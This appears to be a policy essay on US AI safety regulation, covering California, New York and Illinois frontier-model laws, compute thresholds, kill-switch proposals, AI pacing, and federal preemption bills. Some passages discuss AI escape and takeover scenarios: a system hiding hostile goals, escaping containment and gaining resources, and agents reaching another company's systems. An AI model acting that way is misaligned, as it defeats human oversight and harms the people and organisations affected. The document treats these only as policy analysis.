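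Omaar's charge would have been well supported if she had written "principally" rather than "entirely". Under the bill, whether a developer could release a model depended on tests before release, and Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, described the bill as focused principally on the development process. The bill also did not require anyone to measure how well a system performs in ordinary use, which is what the Center means by post-deployment evaluation.

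### Three state laws

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a catastrophic safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and secure their unreleased weights. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

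The Center's *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (Omaar, 2025) is more favourable to the law than its title suggests. Omaar called incident reporting vital and whistleblower protection simple and effective, and thought the law could have been "imperfect but genuine progress" if it were federal. She objected that its revenue test penalises size rather than risk and that its compute threshold misses smaller but capable models. Her decisive objection was that a single state had passed it.

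Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours stronger safety rules, criticised the law as too weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Omaar sees the absence of audits as flexibility. ARI has the stronger argument here, because a published promise puts little pressure on a company if nobody can tell whether the company has broken it.

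New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), and Omaar criticised that law too. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law's main novelty is a yearly independent audit for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Center appears to have issued no statement when Illinois enacted the law, although it revived the yearly audits Omaar had disliked in SB 1047.

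### What a compute threshold misses

All three state laws use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Maldonado criticized this threshold in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026. No model on the market had exceeded the threshold when Biden adopted it in 2023. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first in February 2025. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. She calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

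Maldonado also argues that the threshold misses dangerous models, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. For example, a developer might train a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then use 10^24 to train a small one on its answers. The small model may gain much of the large one's ability, but its own training comes to only 1 per cent of the threshold. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the state removed that provision in March 2026 to match California's wording. The change made state laws more uniform, which the Center generally wants, but it also widened the gap that Maldonado criticizes.

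Reasoning models cause a different problem because they do much of their computing after training. Two models might each use 8 × 10^25 operations in training, but one answers at once while the other spends longer trying several approaches and checking them. The second may be far better at writing an attack program, yet both fall below the law's threshold because the law does not count the computing used to produce answers.

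Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly in consultation with industry. Such a definition addresses what lawmakers care about, but capabilities are harder to measure than computation, and a developer can test them only once the model exists. Test scores also depend on the tools, time and instructions that testers give the model, so a low score may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers did not try hard enough.

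Her two aims may also conflict. She wants the category to stay small, but as training gets cheaper, more models will be able to help with a biological weapon, so a definition that accurately tracked that ability would cover more models every year. The figure of 200 models by 2030 is a problem only if most of them are harmless, and the count doesn't show whether they are.

LawAI (2025) defends compute thresholds as an excellent first filter, with capability evaluations as a complement. The European Union already does something similar, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk but letting the developer show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. This seems better than replacing the threshold outright, because regulators know early whom to watch and developers of harmless models can rebut the presumption. The EU approach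 still needs another way to catch distilled models that fall below the threshold.

SB 53's revenue test addresses about half of Maldonado's critique. It spares small companies the heaviest duties, however many models exceed the compute threshold. A large company can use one safety framework for all its models, so 200 models do not require 200 times the paperwork. But the test does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold, and it lets a well-funded startup with little revenue train a frontier model under the lighter rules.

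### Kill switches

In September 2026, the Center for Data Innovation argued against mandatory kill switches in David Kertai's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem*. Kertai was responding to three proposals. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Senator John Kennedy's (R-LA) AI Emergency Button Act had just failed on the Senate floor. Newsom had ordered his administration to draw up AI safety recommendations, including a kill switch for frontier models.

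According to Kertai, all three would require developers to be able to slow or stop their systems and would let officials order them to do so in an emergency. SB 1047 went less far because its shutdown rules, which Omaar had called "a series of kill switches", gave no agency the power to order a shutdown directly.

Kertai's first worry is that a remote shutdown mechanism would attract hackers who want to disable an AI provider or its customers, and that someone might forge a government order. The danger depends on the mechanism's design. Kertai points out that developers can already shut down their own services, so a mandate would only add a channel for the government's order. An attacker would gain much less from a channel that relies on a verified call to the developer's staff than from a button in a government office.

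Kertai also thinks a shutdown is often the wrong tool. Operators may do better to cancel an agent's passwords, end its session or cut its network access, which would not disrupt other customers. Officials must first work out whose system is responsible, and stopping it does not repair the damage. He cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems, which still needed securing afterwards. These points are a better reason to require a range of emergency controls than to require none.

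Open-weight models are the hardest case for supporters of the kill-switch mandate. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and the developer can't shut it down. The mandate would therefore work only on models that companies run themselves. This is a serious limit, although those models include many of the most capable ones.

Kertai's last argument concerns trust abroad. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to its models in June, foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off without warning. But the government did this without a kill-switch law, and a statute specifying who could order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long might reassure customers more than the current arrangement does.

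Kertai concedes that reliable emergency controls matter and that a shutdown is useful when officials have found a dangerous system and stopping it would end the threat. The remaining dispute is whether to trust developers to shut down such systems themselves. A mandate is useful when a developer could stop a system but hesitates, perhaps because it loses money and customers every hour the system is offline.

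### Castro's argument against a slowdown

Two days before Kertai's article, Castro addressed the larger fear behind such proposals in the Center for Data Innovation's September article on safer AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had said he personally saw a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Castro replied that no such estimate has an empirical basis, because no AI system has ever set out to exterminate humanity and there is no frequency to calculate.

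He is right about the number, which is best read as a measure of how worried one well-informed person is. But the same lack of data stops anyone from calculating that the risk is tiny. Governments have to rely on judgment either way, and even small probabilities matter here, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths.

Castro compares the fear of AI with earlier alarms, including the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays have hit the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, but AI developers have no comparable record.

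He next argues that extinction requires a long chain of events. An AI system must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and overcome any remaining obstacles. If each of these five steps independently had a 50 per cent chance of happening, the probability of all five would be 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. For that probability to reach 10 per cent, each step would need a probability of about 63 per cent.

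The steps are not independent, though, because a vastly more capable system with hostile goals would also be better at hiding them and at getting resources. Suppose the first two steps each have a 50 per cent chance, and each of the other three has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all five is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13 per cent. These inputs are invented, and changing them can produce almost any answer, so counting the steps doesn't show that the risk is small. Castro adds that researchers have demonstrated only pieces of the chain. But nobody could observe the whole chain in time to act.

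Castro also argues that more capable AI could make AI safer by finding software flaws, testing safeguards and helping researchers see how models work. This is plausible, and Amodei, who wants a slowdown, also expects AI to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. But if progress slowed, safety researchers would still have existing models, and they would have longer to use each generation before the next arrived. Castro's argument depends on new capabilities helping defenders sooner than they create new dangers, and his examples do not show that they do.

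The weakest part of the article is its evidence that AI autonomy is still immature. Castro cites self-driving cars that work only in defined conditions and household robots that remain limited. These examples do show that AI struggles with the physical world, but a system escaping human control would first need skill with software and networks, where AI is much further along. In April, Mythos Preview could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. Kertai's article, which the Center published that same week, starts from rogue agents hacking outside systems. Castro himself says the limitations do not make superintelligence impossible or distant.

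### The case for pacing

Proposals to slow AI development differ. Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, instead proposed improving models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Castro replied that such warnings are more than a decade old, but this does not address Amodei's claim about what changed in 2026.

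In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The difficulty, Leicht and Singer (2026) argue in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, is that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI's capabilities. On this view, more time would be valuable even if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, because laws, tests and defences take time to build.

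In November Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Despite the argument over a slowdown, Castro shares some of these positions. He supports dangerous-capability tests, better containment and monitoring, but disagrees with Amodei about the speed limits.

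Amodei has an interest here too, because rules that hold back the whole industry could protect a company already near the front. Terry (2026) reported on December 1, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that his proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against slowing down than anything Castro writes about extinction. If China's best models are only three to eight months behind, the United States could lose its lead by slowing alone for a year. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that the United States can do both, but only if Washington makes a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. Amodei's plan therefore combines AI safety talks with China and continued export controls, which would have to preserve the American lead during the talks.

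## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Omaar objected to SB 53 mainly because a single state had passed it, a position consistent with what ITIF and the Center have argued throughout. In ITIF's statement on the SB 1047 veto in September 2024, Castro asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, and he has since supported successive attempts to do so.

### From the moratorium to the White House framework

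The most sweeping attempt at preemption was the moratorium that Republicans put into the 2025 budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to use, as well as general laws that apply whether or not AI is involved. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years before the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it.

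Castro responded for the Center on the day of the vote, in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025). He called the loss a major setback for American leadership, argued that a pause would have given Congress room to write a single framework, and wanted Congress to try again with a separate bill. But the moratorium did not require Congress to use the time to write a framework. Bullock (2026) describes the moratorium as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing" in *Congress Should Do Something*, first published in Lawfare.

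In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Castro then published his fullest defence of preemption, which answered 15 common questions. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that several House conservatives saw preemption as federal overreach, and that a standalone measure was unlikely to get 60 Senate votes because Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley were opposed.

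Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that aimed at a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in WLF 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's blog). A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order instead directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to review those laws and draft legislation for Congress.

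In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, Castro called this step "prudent and justified" while Congress failed to act. He liked its exceptions for child safety and state procurement, which he thought gave states clear areas of their own. This reading was slightly generous, because the exceptions limited what the administration would ask Congress to preempt, but not which laws the task force could challenge.

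The promised recommendations came on March 20, 2026, in a four-page framework. It called for Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and listed priorities on children's safety, data centres, intellectual property, censorship, innovation and the workforce. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls the framework thin on detail and does not list catastrophic risk among the framework's priorities.

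Castro was much more favorable in *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*. He praised the framework for favoring parental controls over sweeping age checks, targeting AI-enabled fraud, and leaving copyright disputes to the courts. He wanted Congress to add a "light-touch" national law that would still let states enforce their general laws.

### The patchwork argument and its evidence

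Castro (2025) gives the clearest account of the reasoning for preemption in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, published by the Center. Castro argues that state rules will end up conflicting because companies sell AI nationwide, that small firms can least afford to comply with all of them, and that China gains because its companies don't face the same conflicts.

Castro compares AI with air safety, food labelling and interstate trucking, where Congress has set national rules. He also draws a useful distinction between using a product and designing it. States make cyclists wear helmets, but they do not regulate how manufacturers build bicycles. Similarly, he would let a state decide how its police use AI but not how a developer trains a model. This is a good argument against fifty sets of training rules. It is a much weaker argument for preempting a state's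 rules on how a local employer or insurer uses AI, and Castro mostly doesn't use it for that.

The next step in the argument is weaker, because laws can differ without conflicting. For most serious safety incidents, New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, so a developer that meets their deadline also meets California's longer one. The extra paperwork is a nuisance, but no state forbids what another requires. Castro gives a better example of conflict: one legislature might order chatbots to reflect its views on abortion or race while another bans the same answers, and no single product could satisfy both.

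Castro gives no figure for compliance costs in the November article or in his statements on the moratorium, the order and the framework. An estimate would need to show how many companies each law covers, how much work it adds and how much of that work another state already requires. Uniform rules would probably still reduce these costs somewhat. Even ARI (2025), which opposes broad preemption, accepted that preemption would in principle make rules more consistent and compliance simpler.

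Castro says big companies can hire hundreds of lawyers while smaller innovators "get crushed". A heavier burden on small firms is plausible because much legal work costs about the same whatever a company's size. A $200,000 review would take 2 per cent of revenue at a firm earning $10 million, but only 0.002 per cent at one earning $10 billion.

Yet this argument hardly applies to the frontier safety laws that the Center has criticised most, since those laws exempt small companies from their heaviest duties. It applies much better to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law has no size threshold, so a startup has to comply just as Google does.

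The link to China has the least support. Castro asserts that fifty conflicting rulebooks would hand global leadership to China, but he doesn't estimate how much any state law slows an American developer. Without such an estimate, nobody can say how much of the American lead is at stake. American companies were still ahead in 2026 after SB 53 took effect in January, but this is only mild evidence against him because the handful of state laws is far fewer than the fifty he fears.

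### Objections and Castro's replies

The most common objection is that states act because Congress does not. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) drew on the failure of the summer's moratorium to oppose the new attempt at preemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the idea was likely to return in a new form and that the administration's AI Action Plan had already endorsed a more limited version.

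Castro replies that preemption would force Congress to act. He argues that advocates have "zero incentive" to compromise in Washington as long as they can take their proposals to the friendliest state legislature.

Events in 2026 went against Castro's argument. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) negotiated a serious federal bill while the state laws were still in place. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan eventually accepted it in a draft that also put real duties on developers, though she said Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to act. The prospect of preemption may well bring people to the table, as Castro says, but granting it in advance removes one side's reason to negotiate. If Congress had already passed the moratorium, Obernolte would have had much less reason to offer duties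 on developers in return for preemption.

A related objection is that states serve as laboratories, testing policies that others can copy or avoid. Castro thinks this works for schools and housing but not for AI models, because one state's experiment affects developers and users everywhere. He has a point about the spillover, but the experiments have been useful. Bullock found that the federal draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, and Colorado replaced its much-criticised law on algorithmic bias with one that is easier on business. Castro himself praised Trump's December order for leaving room to learn from state proposals that "may offer useful insights".

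Critics also warn that preemption without a federal standard leaves a gap. Castro answers that existing laws on fraud, discrimination, product liability and consumer protection would still apply. He adds that Congress has shown it can act, citing the 2025 Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes. His answer is fair for many everyday harms but fails for frontier safety, because no general consumer law makes a developer publish a plan for catastrophic risks or tell the government if a model's weights are stolen.

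Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, argued that Congress can't settle the division of power over AI all at once. He later suggested that Congress displace state rules on each issue only as it writes federal ones. That would give Castro his national standard for frontier models without a period in which neither state nor federal rules apply, but it would take longer to address the other state rules Castro dislikes.

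### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. Like the state laws, it would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The developers would also have to hire a private auditor, called an independent verification organisation, to check every six months whether they were complying and whether their safeguards were adequate. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that CAISI, as the federal testing institute was then called, would license the auditors and have an authorised budget of $100 million a year instead of its current $15 million.

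In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. The ban would expire after three years and would not cover general laws or laws on how people use or deploy AI.

The Center welcomed the draft. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado called it one of the most serious federal attempts yet, and described its transparency duties, licensed auditors and national standard as "the right building blocks". Eight months earlier, Omaar had criticised SB 1047 partly for requiring yearly third-party audits. Maldonado doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that Congress would require these audits and they would replace state ones. The draft's auditors would also answer to a licensing body, whereas Bullock fears that auditors under Illinois's law would compete for clients by being lenient.

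One of the four changes Maldonado asked for was stronger independent reviews, but she didn't say how to strengthen them. Bullock points out that the draft penalises a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but may not penalise one that hires an auditor and ignores the advice.

She also wanted a compute threshold that would keep pace with the technology. The draft partly provided for this through yearly recommendations, starting in 2028, on updating its definitions. She asked for transparency about AI's "full footprint", which presumably includes everyday effects as well as disasters. She wanted the scope and duration of preemption to reflect states' concerns while still allowing innovation, but left open whether three years was too long or too short. A former state legislator, she took a softer position than Castro, who had warned about fifty rulebooks.

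Other reactions were harsher. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), ARI president Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would be harmful overall as written.

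### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. It would preempt state rules for AI developers only on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the bill targets. States would keep their laws protecting children and their rules on how businesses use AI.

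This is close to what Bullock had recommended, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that preemption would start immediately, although the market for auditors would take years to develop, and that it would never expire. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) supports the first complaint at least in part, since it would give existing developers up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first compliance audit. ARI also worries that careless drafting could block state rules on ordinary safety problems. The bill's clause on incident reporting does cover "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to frontier models or catastrophes.

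The bill partly matches Maldonado's flexible threshold because officials would review the computing cut-off at least every two years, but they could only raise it. Raising it would exempt harmless models as computing gets cheaper, while the small, capable models she worries about would remain exempt.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The Center praised a draft that the bill descends from, but this power is now close to the mandatory kill switches the Center opposes, which Kertai argued against that September. The bill meets some of his concerns, because the secretary would have to give reasons and developers could challenge an order in court.

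Neither measure has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by the middle of that month.

### Three California laws

The table shows how each proposal would probably affect three sets of California rules. AB 2013 covers training-data summaries, SB 53 covers frontier safety, and the state's privacy regulations cover automated decisions, such as those made by software that ranks job applicants. SB 53 was still a bill when the Senate voted on the moratorium, so its entry in the moratorium column assumes it was already law.

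| California law | 2025 moratorium | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013, training data | Blocked | Preempted | Probably survives |
| SB 53, frontier safety | Blocked, with no federal substitute | Replaced by similar federal duties | Mostly replaced by similar federal duties |
| Privacy rules on automated decisions | Probably blocked | Disputed | Probably survive |
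| Length of preemption | Ten years, later cut to five | Three years | No end date |

The moratorium is the simplest case. AB 2013 and SB 53 regulate AI models, and the privacy rules regulate automated decision systems, which the moratorium covered by name. California could have argued that the privacy rules were part of a general law, but a Senate Commerce Committee document listed such provisions among those at risk.

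The June draft would preempt AB 2013 because that law specifies what developers must disclose about training. Trahan's office and Bullock agree on this but disagree about rules for automated decisions. Her office says the draft would preserve consumer privacy laws and rules on the use of AI, while Bullock thinks it would almost certainly preempt some of California's privacy regulations.

Whether a state rule is preempted depends largely on whether it applies to the use of AI or its development. A rule requiring employers to tell applicants that software is ranking them is probably not preempted, because the duty arises when the employer uses the software. Requiring a company to assess the risks before it trains that software concerns development, so that rule is probably preempted.

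Courts may also look past a law's wording to its practical effect. Bullock cites a Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the court struck down the sales ban because it did so in practice. Courts could strike down a state law on chatbots for the same reason if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

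The FRONTIER Act would probably not preempt AB 2013, because the training data summary it requires isn't mainly about catastrophic risk. This fits poorly with Castro's argument about small firms, since the bill would remove state laws whose heaviest duties fall on the largest developers but keep one that applies to startups.

### Two coalitions in Congress

In his November 2026 Center for Data Innovation article on Congress, Castro described two possible bipartisan alliances that might pass a federal law.

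One coalition would join progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who distrust large technology companies. Castro illustrated it with the unlikely partnership between Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. He expected this coalition to seek bans on new data centres, sweeping limits on children's access to AI and tougher competition policy, as well as the pauses and safety rules he had warned about. It might also push for heavy taxes on AI companies or a public stake in their wealth through a sovereign wealth fund. He conceded that some of these ideas address legitimate concerns.

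The coalition Castro prefers would make data centres pay their fair share of electricity costs and meet environmental standards. It would also fund AI-enabled science and speed up the use of AI in health care, education and transport. Castro wants to go beyond retraining and a safety net for workers by helping businesses redesign jobs and adopt new technology, partly through a national robotics strategy. This active programme for government is much like the one Omaar put to the Trump administration in 2025.

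The division between populists and pragmatists is less clear than he suggests. He assigns "expansive regulations" on model safety to the populists and "sensible safeguards" to the pragmatists, but compulsory audits could be either, and the Center had endorsed them in June. The FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, three from each party, look like his pragmatic coalition, yet their bill would let the government halt a model.

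Both coalitions would have difficulty getting enough votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) observes that members of the incoming Congress want heavier AI regulation but that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. The populists would therefore need two-thirds of both chambers if Trump vetoed their bill. The pragmatists might get his signature, but to preempt state laws they would still need 60 votes in the Senate, where populist Republicans have helped to defeat preemption before.
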